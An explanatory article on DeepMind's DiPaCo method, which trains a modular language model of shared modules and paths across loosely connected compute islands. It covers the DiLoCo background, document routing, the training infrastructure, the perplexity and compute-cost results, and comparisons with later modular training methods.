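# DiPaCo: DeepMind's method for training a modular language model on loosely connected compute islands

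## Why training needs fast connections, and how DiLoCo reduced the traffic

DiPaCo (Distributed Path Composition) is a method for training a language model on many separate groups of computer chips that rarely exchange data. Google DeepMind published it in 2024. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. DiPaCo builds one from interchangeable parts, called modules, and trains many routes through them at once, each on its own group of chips. Each route, called a path, works as a small language model by itself. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presented the method as a first prototype. Its paths had only 150 million parameters each, and it saved training time by using far more computation than an ordinary model of similar quality needs.

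The usual way of training large models requires all the chips to sit close together on very fast connections. DiPaCo responds to this constraint and builds on an earlier attempt to loosen it, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips in one place

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

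*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps by which a model is trained. In each step, the model first predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. Finally, an update rule called the optimiser moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Large runs typically process one to ten million tokens per step.

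Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that training a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take one graphics processor more than three years. The standard way to speed this up is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The next step cannot begin until the averaging ends, because its gradients depend on the updated parameters.

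A gradient contains one number per parameter, so the traffic grows with the model. For a model of 128 million parameters, at two bytes per number, the chips have to combine 256 megabytes at every update. *The Big Send-off* (2025) gives a figure of 4 gigabytes per step for a model of a billion parameters, at four bytes each. A connection of 1 gigabit per second needs 32 seconds to carry 4 gigabytes once, but standard training requires an exchange every few hundred milliseconds.

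Over a whole run, the delay becomes prohibitive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of text with data parallelism would take 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 109 hours at 1 gigabit per second. In their simulations, data parallelism needed about 100 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, and about 300 for a model of 100 billion parameters.

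The online guide How To Scale Your Model, in its chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, derives a condition for when chips start to wait. Computing time grows with the number of tokens each chip handles, while the time for the exchange depends only on the number of parameters. Data parallelism therefore keeps the chips busy as long as

$$\frac{B}{X} > \frac{C}{W}$$

where B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips, C the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a chip performs per second and W its network bandwidth in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p chip on its fast internal network, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip. Put a link of 1 gigabit per second in each direction into the same formula and the threshold rises to roughly 1.8 million tokens per chip, at which point a normal batch could occupy only a handful of chips. Enlarging the batch helps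 up to a point, but the gradient eventually becomes almost free of noise and further text adds little to each step.

A mixture of experts, a common design for large models, also needs fast links. Some of its layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them, so the model can hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. In the usual form, the router selects experts separately for each token, and all experts still synchronise at every training step. In their DiPaCo paper, Douillard and colleagues wrote that these models made the most efficient use of training computation at the time, but noted that they need even more chips in one place than a plain model that uses as many parameters per token.

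### From federated averaging to DiLoCo

The alternative is to exchange results less often. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed a way to do this for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to keep users' data on the phones, and they estimated upload speeds at 1 megabyte per second or less. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains the model for many steps on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the parameters. In experiments, this needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging results at every step.

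Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can give a useful network if both started training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than both. Federated averaging and DiLoCo both meet this condition because each round starts from a common model.

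Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, then rewrote the averaging step. If the shared model is x and n devices return the models x₁ to xₙ, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;=\; x - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x - x_i)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary training update, with the average change in place of the gradient and a step size of 1. The server can therefore use another step size or a more elaborate optimiser. DiLoCo is one of the resulting methods, with optimisers and a round length that suit language models.

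### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo trains a model across several compute islands, which are groups of chips with fast connections within each group and slow connections between groups. The islands may use different types of chip. Each island runs one worker, a program that trains its own copy of the model. Before training, the developers divide the text into k shards, one for each of the k workers.

At the start of each round, every worker copies the shared parameters, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. It then takes H inner steps, which are ordinary training updates on its own shard. The worker uses AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, which adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. H is large (500 in the main experiment), and the islands exchange nothing during these steps.

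Each worker then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference to a central server. The average of these differences is the outer gradient:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

DiLoCo subtracts the workers' new parameters from the old shared ones so that the difference, Δ, has the sign of a gradient. A step against Δ then moves the shared parameters towards the workers' new ones.

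The server now takes one outer step with Nesterov momentum, a rule that accumulates past updates so that movement in a consistent direction speeds up. In its usual form the rule keeps a running total v and computes

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\Delta + \mu v)$$

Douillard and colleagues set the step size η to 0.7 and the momentum μ to 0.9. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the outer gradient is their average, 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92, but the first outer step with momentum sets it to about 0.89, which is further than either worker moved it. The server then sends the new parameters to all workers, and the next round begins.

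Plain gradient descent, which corresponds to federated averaging, gave poor results as the outer rule, and so did Adam, a close relative of AdamW. If H is set to 1 and both the inner and outer steps use plain gradient descent, DiLoCo becomes data parallelism with a large batch.

Each exchange is as big as one in data parallelism, but there are H times fewer of them, so the workers communicate every few minutes. They keep AdamW's running averages local, since sending those too would have tripled the traffic without a significant gain. DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak load, because all the parameters still travel in one burst, as the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) pointed out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. On very slow links the chips therefore still lose a lot of time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that chips under plain DiLoCo spend 53%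 of their time computing at 200 megabits per second and 36% at 100. Several successors to DiLoCo try to fix this weakness.

### The 2023 experiment

The DiLoCo and DiPaCo experiments both measure quality by perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text it has not trained on. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

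where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in fifteen would have a perplexity of 15. Lower is better, and a comparison makes sense only between models that use the same test text and the same set of tokens.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They first trained a single copy in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued from that copy with DiLoCo for 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500. The alternatives all started from the same copy.

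| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Exchange between workers | Time | Computation and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, 64,000 steps | none | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | none | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The time column counts steps and leaves out any waiting for the network, which would slow data parallelism most. Even so, DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism with the same computation and 500 times less communication. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since the team searched for good settings for the outer optimiser but left the inner optimisation unchanged. In the last row, the same computation spent on one long sequence of updates produced a better model than DiLoCo but took eight times as long. Douillard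 and colleagues attributed DiLoCo's lower efficiency to the outer step, which in effect uses too large a batch. DiPaCo makes the same trade-off on a larger scale, using computation less efficiently to shorten training.

The method still worked well when workers communicated infrequently. With H at 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with H at 50, for a twentieth of the communication. When the team randomly discarded each worker's outer gradient half of the time, perplexity rose by at most 2.1%. Starting from random parameters, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, raised perplexity by about 0.1 points. How the text was divided among the shards also made little difference. Perplexity was 15.02 in the main test, where the team grouped similar texts together so that each worker trained on different material, and 15.08 with randomly mixed shards.

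The largest of these models had 400 million parameters, while the leading models in 2023 had about a thousand times as many. Adding workers also soon stopped helping much. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 workers and 14.96 with 64, hardly better than with eight workers, which used an eighth of the computation of the 64-worker run. In the DiPaCo paper, Douillard and colleagues explained that a model of this size lacks the capacity to use so much extra training.

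A larger model would have that capacity, but under DiLoCo every worker has to hold all of it. How To Scale Your Model gives a rule of thumb that parameters and optimiser data together take about 10 bytes per parameter. A chip with 96 gigabytes of memory therefore has room for roughly 9 billion parameters. The chips on one island can split a model among themselves, so 16 of them could store at most about 150 billion parameters, ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results. Storing DiLoCo's outer parameters and momentum on the island as well would lower that limit, since Douillard and colleagues calculate in their 2025 paper that these add two thirds to the memory that data parallelism needs.

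With DiLoCo, the smallest island limits the size of the model. Adding a hundred islands of the same size would let the developers process more text in the same time, but it would not allow a larger model, and adding one smaller island would force the model to shrink. DiPaCo avoids this limit by applying DiLoCo's exchange to single modules, so that a worker needs room for only one path.

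## How DiPaCo builds and trains a model from paths

Douillard and colleagues, who published DiPaCo in March 2024, designed it on the assumption that computation is relatively cheap, communication is relatively expensive, and no single island can hold a model as large as its developers would like. They admit in the paper that the assumptions about cost were "not realistic" at the time. Companies usually kept their chips together, which made communication cheap, while the chips themselves were expensive.

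Douillard and colleagues thought this might soon change. If training outgrew what one site could hold, communication would require relatively more resources. Better methods for distributed training could also allow simpler facilities, making more computation available. They suspected that the field was in a loop, with engineers building data centres for the standard way of training and researchers designing models for those data centres. Ranzato (2023), a member of the team, had gone further six months earlier in the lecture slides *Large-Scale Continual Learning*, predicting that no single organisation would ever have enough computing power and that developers would have to cooperate.

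The assumptions also led the team to measure success by the perplexity a model reached in a given training time, without trying to save computation. A method that finishes sooner by using many times more computation can do well by this measure but badly when models are compared at equal training FLOPs.

### Levels, modules and paths

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, passes text through a stack of similar blocks. DiPaCo divides the stack into levels of several consecutive blocks and keeps several versions of a level, called modules, each with its own parameters. A path takes one module from each level. In the experiments, every path had 12 blocks and 150 million parameters.

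If a model has L levels and level l has K_l modules, then

$$\text{modules} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} K_l, \qquad \text{paths} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} K_l$$

A 16×16 model has two levels of 16 modules each, so its 32 modules form 256 paths. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of parameters. An 8×8 model has 64 paths but only 1.2 billion parameters, whereas 64 separate models, each the size of one path, would have 9.6 billion. Douillard and colleagues call a set of separate models a flat mixture, and they compared DiPaCo with one.

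Each worker holds only one path, so developers can enlarge the model by adding modules without making any island bigger. After training, a computer also needs only one path to process a text. But each path must fit on its island, so island size still limits how large a network can process any one text.

The developers can choose how much the paths share. If every level has only one module, all paths are the same and DiPaCo becomes DiLoCo, while if the paths share nothing, it becomes a flat mixture. A module that many paths share learns from more text, but it has to suit all of those paths. Ranzato had warned in his slides that flat mixtures eventually overfit as they add networks, with each network fitting the peculiarities of its own small shard and predicting new text less well. He preferred mixtures with shared parts, but noted that good routing is hard to learn, the engineering is complex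 and such models are hard to distribute. DiPaCo's routing, training method and infrastructure address these problems.

### Choosing a path for each document

DiPaCo chooses a path once per document, using the first 32 tokens, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts routes every token separately. During training, the rest of the document stays on that path, so the island never needs a module from elsewhere partway through a text. The first 32 tokens are left out of the perplexity calculation for both DiPaCo and the ordinary models in the comparison. *EMO* (2026) falls between the two approaches. Its router picks a pool of experts for each document, and each token is then routed within that pool.

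Because the choice of path depends only on a document's opening, the developers can assign documents to paths before training. They run the router over the whole dataset and store each path's documents as a separate shard. Each worker can then train for hundreds of steps with its own text and parameters. If the router were still learning during those steps, as in an ordinary mixture of experts, documents could change paths and the islands would have to keep sending each other text.

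The router needs a numerical description of each document's opening. To get one, the team first trained an ordinary model of 150 million parameters, which also supplied the starting parameters for all the paths. This model's last block produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The description, z, is the average of these vectors over the first 32 tokens.

The simplest routing method is k-means, a standard way of sorting data into k groups. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its documents, and repeats. A document then goes to shard

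$$r(z) = \arg\min_{i}\,\lVert z - c_i\rVert^2$$

where c₁ to c_k are the final centres. When k is large, some groups receive very few documents. The team therefore also tried product k-means, which cuts z into two halves and sorts each half separately. Sixteen groups for each half give 256 combinations, which form a grid like that of the modules in a 16×16 model.

Both versions group documents by resemblance and take no account of how well a path predicts them. Discriminative routing, which gave better results, does. Douillard and colleagues set aside 0.5% of the C4 dataset and trained the paths for a while on shards from k-means. They then had every path score every reserved document, and recorded the winner:

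$$\text{best path} = \arg\max_{p}\,\sum_{j}\ln P_p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Here P_p is the probability that path p gives to token t_j given the tokens before it. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the winning path from z alone. The classifier reassigned all the documents to shards, and the paths continued training on the new shards.

At first the classifier assigned too few documents to paths that had performed best on only a few, and it often left a path with none. The team adjusted the classifier until each path's share of the documents matched the share on which it had performed best. The procedure can be repeated, since paths trained on better shards give better information about where documents belong. Most of the gain came from the first repetition, and the main experiments used only one.

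Scoring takes more computation as the number of paths grows. Scoring 0.5% of the documents with 256 paths takes as much computation as running one path over the entire dataset about 1.3 times. A 32×32×32 model would have 32,768 paths, and scoring the same share of documents would take as much as about 164 runs. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that scoring with all paths cannot scale to that many. They also suggested training only a sample of the paths in each round, since few developers could find enough chips for all of them, but they did not test this.

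Having more paths also leaves less text for each one. For the 16×16 model, the team placed every training document in its two best-matching shards instead of one. This overlap makes each path less specialised but helps prevent overfitting. It takes more storage but no extra computation, because each path still trains for the same number of steps.

After training, the paths no longer need to exchange parameters, so the system can choose a path more often. This helps when a document changes subject halfway through, because its first 32 tokens are then a poor guide to the later parts. For evaluation, the team trained a second router, a language model that predicts at any token which path will do best on the rest of the document. The evaluation program divides a text into chunks of, say, 128 tokens, and after each chunk the router selects the path for the next one.

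Switching paths partway through a text takes little extra computation when the model only scores text that already exists. It takes more when the model generates text. A language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, but a new path can't use the old path's results and has to process the earlier text itself. Douillard and colleagues did not try to reduce this extra computation.

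### Training shared modules

The DiPaCo paper illustrates training with a small model that has four paths. All four share one module at level 1, and each of the other levels has two modules.

| Path | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2a | 3a |
| 2 | 1 | 2a | 3b |
| 3 | 1 | 2b | 3a |
| 4 | 1 | 2b | 3b |

At the start of a round, each of four workers copies the three modules of its path. It then trains the path on its own shard with AdamW, for 150 inner steps in one of the experiments, without contacting the others. Afterwards DiPaCo carries out DiLoCo's outer step separately for every module, using only the workers whose paths contain it. For module e at level l, the outer gradient is

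$$\Delta_{l,e}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{P_{l,e}}\sum_{i}\left(\theta_{l,e}^{(t-1)} - \theta_{l,e,i}^{(t)}\right)$$

where P_{l,e} is the number of paths through the module, the sum covers those paths, and θ_{l,e,i} stands for the module's parameters on worker i after the inner steps.

Module 2a belongs to paths 1 and 2. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that one of its parameters starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 on worker 1 and at 0.96 on worker 2. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so the outer gradient is 0.07. DiPaCo uses the same outer settings as DiLoCo, a learning rate of 0.7 and Nesterov momentum of 0.9. With no momentum from earlier rounds, the new value is

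$$1.00 - 0.7 \times (0.07 + 0.9 \times 0.07) \approx 0.907$$

Workers 1 and 2 both begin the next round with 0.907. Workers 3 and 4 never receive this number, because their paths use module 2b. They still influence module 2a indirectly, because worker 3 helps train module 3a, which worker 1 uses together with 2a, and all four workers train module 1.

All modules of a level start out identical because every path starts from the same ordinary model. They diverge because they train on different shards. The copies of one module also have different neighbours. Module 2a passes its output to 3a on worker 1 and to 3b on worker 2. The outer step repeatedly returns the two copies to common values, which keeps 2a usable in both paths.

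One of several refinements to this basic scheme is to give each path some modules of its own, which adds parameters without making any path larger. In experiments with this refinement, every path kept its own version of four of the 12 blocks and of the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. This raised the total for an 8×8 model from 1.2 to 5.3 billion parameters.

A path-specific module has only one copy, so there is nothing to average, but the team still applied the outer step to it because the model learned faster that way. Douillard and colleagues had seen the same effect when they ran DiLoCo with a single worker. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues later studied the effect in training without separate islands (*SNOO*, 2025). In their larger tests, training without the outer step needed roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality. Part of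 the benefit of DiLoCo and DiPaCo therefore seems to come from the outer optimiser itself, which developers can also use when all their chips are in one place.

Shards also differ in size. A plain average gives each path the same influence, so a document in a small shard counts for more than one in a large shard. DiPaCo corrects for this by weighting each worker's change by the size of its shard. If path 1 in the example had three times as many documents as path 2, the outer gradient would be 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.085 instead of 0.07.

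DiPaCo also corrects for the number of paths through a module. In their DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that the averaged outer gradient shrank with the square root of the number of workers when the workers trained on different kinds of text, because changes in different directions partly cancel out. In a DiPaCo model with path-specific modules, some modules average over 16 paths and others do no averaging, so the heavily shared ones would change too little without a correction. The team therefore multiplied each module's outer gradient by the square root of the number of paths through it. The factor is 4 for 16 paths and √2 for module 2a, where it would take the parameter in the example to about 0.868 instead of 0.907.

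Douillard and colleagues justified the square root by intuition and by what they observed in training. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) provide some theoretical support in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*. In a simplified case with plain gradient descent, they found that averaging over more workers reduces the noise in the outer gradient, so training can remain stable with larger outer steps. However, their workers all draw on the same data, while DiPaCo's paths train on different data by design.

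Paths trained on small shards can still overfit. To limit this, the team could hold back a few documents from each shard and keep, for each path, the parameters that best predicted them. This early stopping helped most when there were many shards.

### Running hundreds of paths

Each worker in these experiments used up to 16 A100 graphics processors. Training all 256 paths at the same time would have required 4,096, so the team often ran fewer workers than there were paths. The workers trained one set of paths after another until all the paths had completed the round. The paper describes the largest model as using 256 islands, but 256 is the number of paths, not the number of separate sites that took part.

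A central queue holds the training tasks, each consisting of a path, a shard and a number of steps. A free worker takes the next task and trains the path for a couple of minutes. It then saves the resulting parameters as a checkpoint in Google's distributed file system and records the checkpoint's location in a shared database. Workers never communicate with each other directly, and they may use different types of chip in different regions.

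Other programs, which Douillard and colleagues call outer optimisation executors, monitor the database. Each handles one module or a small group of modules. It loads the checkpoints for those modules as they appear and adds them to a running sum, so most of the averaging is done by the time the slowest worker finishes. If a checkpoint is far away, a copying service first moves it closer. A path can begin its next round as soon as its own modules are ready, without waiting for the others. The outer update took less than two minutes per round on average, but a training task takes about as long, so the delay would be considerable if the two did not overlap.

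The design also tolerates interruptions. The team added a backup pool of workers that run at low priority on any free chips and lose them when a more important job needs them. When a worker disappears, the queue gives its task to another, and at most a few minutes of training are lost. The queue regularly saves its state, and a monitoring program restarts any part that stops responding. Training continues as long as at least one worker is available.

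DiPaCo's training depends on central services that belong to one operator. The workers can be far apart, but each needs access to the same queue, file system and database, and the system accepts whatever parameters a worker saves. This is reasonable inside one company, but if strangers supplied the chips, someone would have to check their results.

The paper also does not report where the islands were or how much bandwidth connected them. The exchange for a single path is fairly small. At four bytes per number, 150 million parameters take up 600 megabytes, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second carries in about five seconds. For 256 paths, the file system has to receive more than 150 gigabytes per round. These figures suggest that slow links could be enough for individual workers, but the team did not publish a test of this. By contrast, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which describes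 a later version of DiLoCo, specifies four regions of the United States and links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

In the long term, Douillard and colleagues hoped that a whole community would build a model and keep developing it indefinitely. Different researchers would design paths for different tasks, train them on any available hardware and make new models from existing modules. Ranzato had described the same idea in 2023 as a "Distributed Never-Ending Learning System" whose parts people could add, remove or update over time. In the 2024 experiments, however, a single team trained paths of identical design on one dataset, and the set of modules stayed fixed throughout each run.

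## What the DiPaCo experiments showed

Douillard and colleagues trained their DiPaCo models on C4, the collection of web text they had also used for DiLoCo. The largest was a 16×16 model, with 256 paths of 150 million parameters each. They compared it with an ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The dense model had 1.3 billion parameters and 24 blocks, twice as many blocks as each path.

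Both models took 88,000 training steps. For DiPaCo, the first 24,000 trained a single small model that provided the starting parameters for all the paths, and each path then trained for 64,000 more. But each step of the dense model processes one batch of 512 sequences, while each step of DiPaCo processes a batch of that size on every path. The team warned that this is not the usual way to compare models, because DiPaCo sees far more text and uses far more computation per step. They compared by steps because the number of steps roughly tracks elapsed time when all the paths train at once.

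### The match with the 1.3-billion-parameter model

According to the abstract of the DiPaCo paper, the model is better than a dense billion-parameter model. Whether it is depends on how often the system is allowed to choose a path.

| Model | Choice of path | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DiPaCo 16×16 | once per sequence | 12.39 |
| DiPaCo 16×16, early stopping | once per sequence | 12.22 |
| DiPaCo 16×16, early stopping | every 128 tokens | 11.48 |
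| DiPaCo 16×16, early stopping | every 64 tokens | 11.38 |
| DiPaCo 16×16, early stopping | every 16 tokens | 11.26 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion parameters | none | 11.41 |

When DiPaCo chose one path per sequence, its perplexity was about 7% higher than the dense model's. This was still much lower than the 16.23 scored by a single model the size of one path after the same number of steps. DiPaCo matched the dense model only when a second router could select a new path every 64 tokens.

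Douillard and colleagues point out that DiPaCo then matches the dense model while using less than a sixth as many parameters at any time. That figure excludes the router, which started as a copy of the same 150-million-parameter model and so needs about as much computation per token as a path.

Frequent re-routing also takes much less computation in a test than during generation, when each new path has to recompute the stored values for all earlier tokens. If a model generates 1,024 tokens and switches paths after every 64, it has to reprocess 7,680 earlier tokens over 15 switches, 7.5 times the length of the text. Switching every 128 tokens would reduce this to 3,584 and raise perplexity by only 0.1 points.

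For this reason, researchers at the chip company Graphcore judged in a short review of the paper that re-routing every 64 tokens was unlikely to be practical. Douillard and colleagues listed the recomputation as a limitation of DiPaCo but noted that it matters less for tasks where most texts stay on one subject. The comparison of 12.22 with 11.41 is therefore more realistic for generating long texts.

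### What the saved time cost

The team reported that DiPaCo took 45% less time to train than the dense model. It used 256 islands, each with one-eighth as many chips as the dense model used, so it had 32 times as many chips in total. At 16 chips per island, DiPaCo would have used 4,096 chips and the dense model 128. If all of DiPaCo's chips ran for the whole training period, its total device-time would be 32 × 0.55, or about 18 times that of the dense model. It would be about 13 times if 255 of the islands were used for other work during the first 24,000 steps, when there was only one small model to train.

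The DiPaCo paper gives no total for device-time or FLOPs, but its settings allow a rough estimate of both. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens contains 524,288 tokens. For the dense model this gives

$$6 \times (1.3\times10^{9}) \times 88{,}000 \times 524{,}288 \approx 3.6\times10^{20}$$

and for the 256 paths

$$6 \times (1.5\times10^{8}) \times 64{,}000 \times 524{,}288 \times 256 \approx 7.7\times10^{21}$$

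By this estimate, DiPaCo used roughly 21 times as much computation as the dense model. The 24,000 initial steps add less than 1%, and the estimate excludes the computation used to score documents for the router. Counting repeats, the paths together processed about 8.6 trillion tokens, compared with 46 billion for the dense model. DiPaCo's computation could have trained the dense model on nearly a trillion tokens.

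The dense model could not simply have used the extra chips to finish sooner. Splitting its batch across 4,096 processors would leave each with 128 tokens, while How To Scale Your Model estimates that well-connected TPU chips need about 2,550 each to stay busy. DiPaCo can use thousands of chips because each path has its own batch. This helps a developer with many idle chips in different places, but for one who pays for every hour of chip time, it would be a very expensive way to cut training time by 45%.

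The saving also requires all 256 paths to train at the same time, and the team often had fewer workers than paths. With 128 workers, the 64,000 steps would take twice as long, and the whole run would take about 95% as long as the dense model. With 64 workers, it would take 1.75 times as long as the dense model. These figures assume equally fast workers and ignore the outer steps.

Adding more paths continued to improve the model. With one path chosen per sequence, perplexity fell from 14.86 for a 2×4 model to 13.37 for an 8×8 model and 12.39 for the 16×16 model. Each doubling of the number of paths lowered perplexity by about half a point and doubled the computation.

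### Whether sharing modules helped

Sharing modules makes training more complicated than in a flat mixture, whose workers never have to exchange parameters. Douillard and colleagues compared the two designs using the same amount of computation.

| Model | Paths | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPaCo 2×4 | 8 | 0.5 billion | 14.86 |
| Flat mixture | 8 | 1.2 billion | 14.62 |
| DiPaCo 8×8 | 64 | 1.2 billion | 13.37 |
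| Flat mixture | 64 | 9.6 billion | 12.76 |
| DiPaCo 8×8 with path-specific modules | 64 | 5.3 billion | 12.70 |

At both sizes, the flat mixture did better than the DiPaCo model that shared all its modules across paths, but the flat mixture also had many more parameters. When the team gave each path some modules of its own, DiPaCo led the flat mixture by 0.06 points. That lead is too small to show that sharing improves quality, but DiPaCo had 45% fewer parameters.

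Sharing also gets more out of a given number of parameters. The 8×8 model and the flat mixture of eight paths both have 1.2 billion parameters, but the 8×8 model scored 1.25 points better. It took eight times as much computation, because it has eight times as many paths to train. With only eight paths, DiPaCo made poor use of its computation. The 2×4 model scored worse than the single small model trained for eight times as many steps, which reached 14.72.

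The case for sharing modules between paths is stronger at 256 paths, where flat mixtures overfit. After 10,000 steps, flat mixtures with 8, 16 and 256 paths had perplexities of 14.6, 13.9 and 14.2. Overlapping shards and early stopping improved the 256-path mixture to 13.6, but it still overfitted by 64,000 steps. The 16×16 model, which also used overlapping shards, did not overfit. Each of its modules was trained on the shards of 16 paths instead of one.

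The advantage of sharing modules depends on the amount of text. The team noted that flat mixtures can perform better when there are few shards for the size of the dataset, so a dataset larger than C4 should allow more separate paths before they overfit. The paper gives no final score for a flat mixture of 256 paths, so the size of the benefit from sharing is uncertain.

How the data was divided into shards mattered about as much as whether modules were shared or separate. In a short test with an 8×8 model, perplexity was 17.2 with k-means, 16.8 with product k-means and 16.5 with discriminative routing. In a flat mixture of 16 paths, one round of discriminative routing lowered perplexity from 14.0 to 13.38, and two more rounds lowered it only to 13.25.

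Infrequent communication, by contrast, hardly affected quality. The team also trained DiPaCo models in the ordinary way, with all paths combining their gradients for each module at every step. The versions trained with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges were 0.3 points better for a 2×2 model and 0.6 better for a 4×4 model. For an 8×8 model they were 0.1 worse, with hundreds of times less communication. The outer optimiser may explain part of DiLoCo's lead in the smaller models, since the synchronised versions used AdamW alone and Kallusky and colleagues found that an outer step helps even without separate islands. Up to 64 paths, the largest size compared, DiPaCo's heavy use of computation does not seem to come from the infrequent exchanges.

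### Whether later methods use computation more efficiently

Douillard and colleagues called poor FLOP efficiency DiPaCo's most salient limitation and said they had made no effort to improve it. They also tested only one path size and one dataset, and did not study scaling laws, which describe how a model's quality changes with its size and training computation. Their results therefore do not show whether modular training has to use so much computation. Later work indicates it does not, at least compared with dense models. But those experiments used simpler designs, and none tested modules that many paths share and synchronise occasionally.

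The closest parallel is SmallTalk LM, a flat mixture developed at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, *No Need to Talk*, 2024). Each expert, the equivalent of a DiPaCo path, has its own tiny router model of 4.4 million parameters. Every router scores the first 256 tokens of a text, and the text goes to the expert whose router predicted them best. During training, every expert receives an equal share of the text. The routers exchange small amounts of data about 100 times while they train, and the experts then train without communication.

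Adding paths to DiPaCo increases the total amount of training, because each path trains for the same number of steps however many paths there are. SmallTalk LM, a method by Filippova and colleagues, instead divides a fixed amount of training among its experts. They compared it with a dense model that was the same size as each expert and trained on the same total number of tokens. With experts of 1.3 billion parameters, SmallTalk LM's perplexity was up to almost 18% lower than the dense model's, and training took less than 1% more computation.

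They also ran a comparison much like DiPaCo's. A mixture of 32 experts with 335 million parameters each, using one choice of expert per text, reached a perplexity of 9.07, against 9.11 for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. The mixture took 2.5×10²¹ FLOPs to train, 14% more than the dense model's 2.2×10²¹, but needed only about a third as much computation to run. DiPaCo used an estimated 21 times as much training computation as its dense counterpart. The perplexities are not comparable with DiPaCo's because the test texts differ.

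*Decentralized Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes it as established that such separate training works for language models and extends the method to models that also process images. However, a dense model is a fairly weak baseline, since ordinary mixtures of experts use training compute more efficiently.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Every contributor starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original one. All the experts learn to work with this same frozen copy, so they can later be combined into a single mixture without being trained together.

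In a test with four datasets, FlexOlmo, whose experts trained separately, averaged 47.8 points on 24 tasks. A mixture whose experts trained jointly scored 46.3 with the same training computation, which let it process only half as much text. With twice the computation, enough to process the same text, it scored 51.5. This comparison excludes the computation used to train the public model, which Shi and colleagues had first trained on a trillion tokens with 512 H100 processors. The experts in their full version saw 400 billion tokens between them, so most of the training text still went through one large, tightly connected run.

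Merged models can also take more computation to run. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained three copies of a 410-million-parameter model separately on code, science and fiction, then trained a router to combine their predictions. The combination reached a loss of 2.218, close to the 2.229 reached by one model that received the same total training. But all three copies have to process every token, which triples the computation needed to run the model. SmallTalk LM and the version of DiPaCo that chooses a path once per text avoid this because only one expert or path processes each text.

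All these methods still require every island to hold a complete language model. In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) instead split a model of 1.3 billion parameters by depth. Two workers each trained six of its 12 layers, with layers from a small, frozen model standing in for the missing half, and the researchers then joined the two halves. The joined model's perplexity was 20.3. When the halves were trained on the same data without the frozen model, they fitted together badly and perplexity was 38.9.

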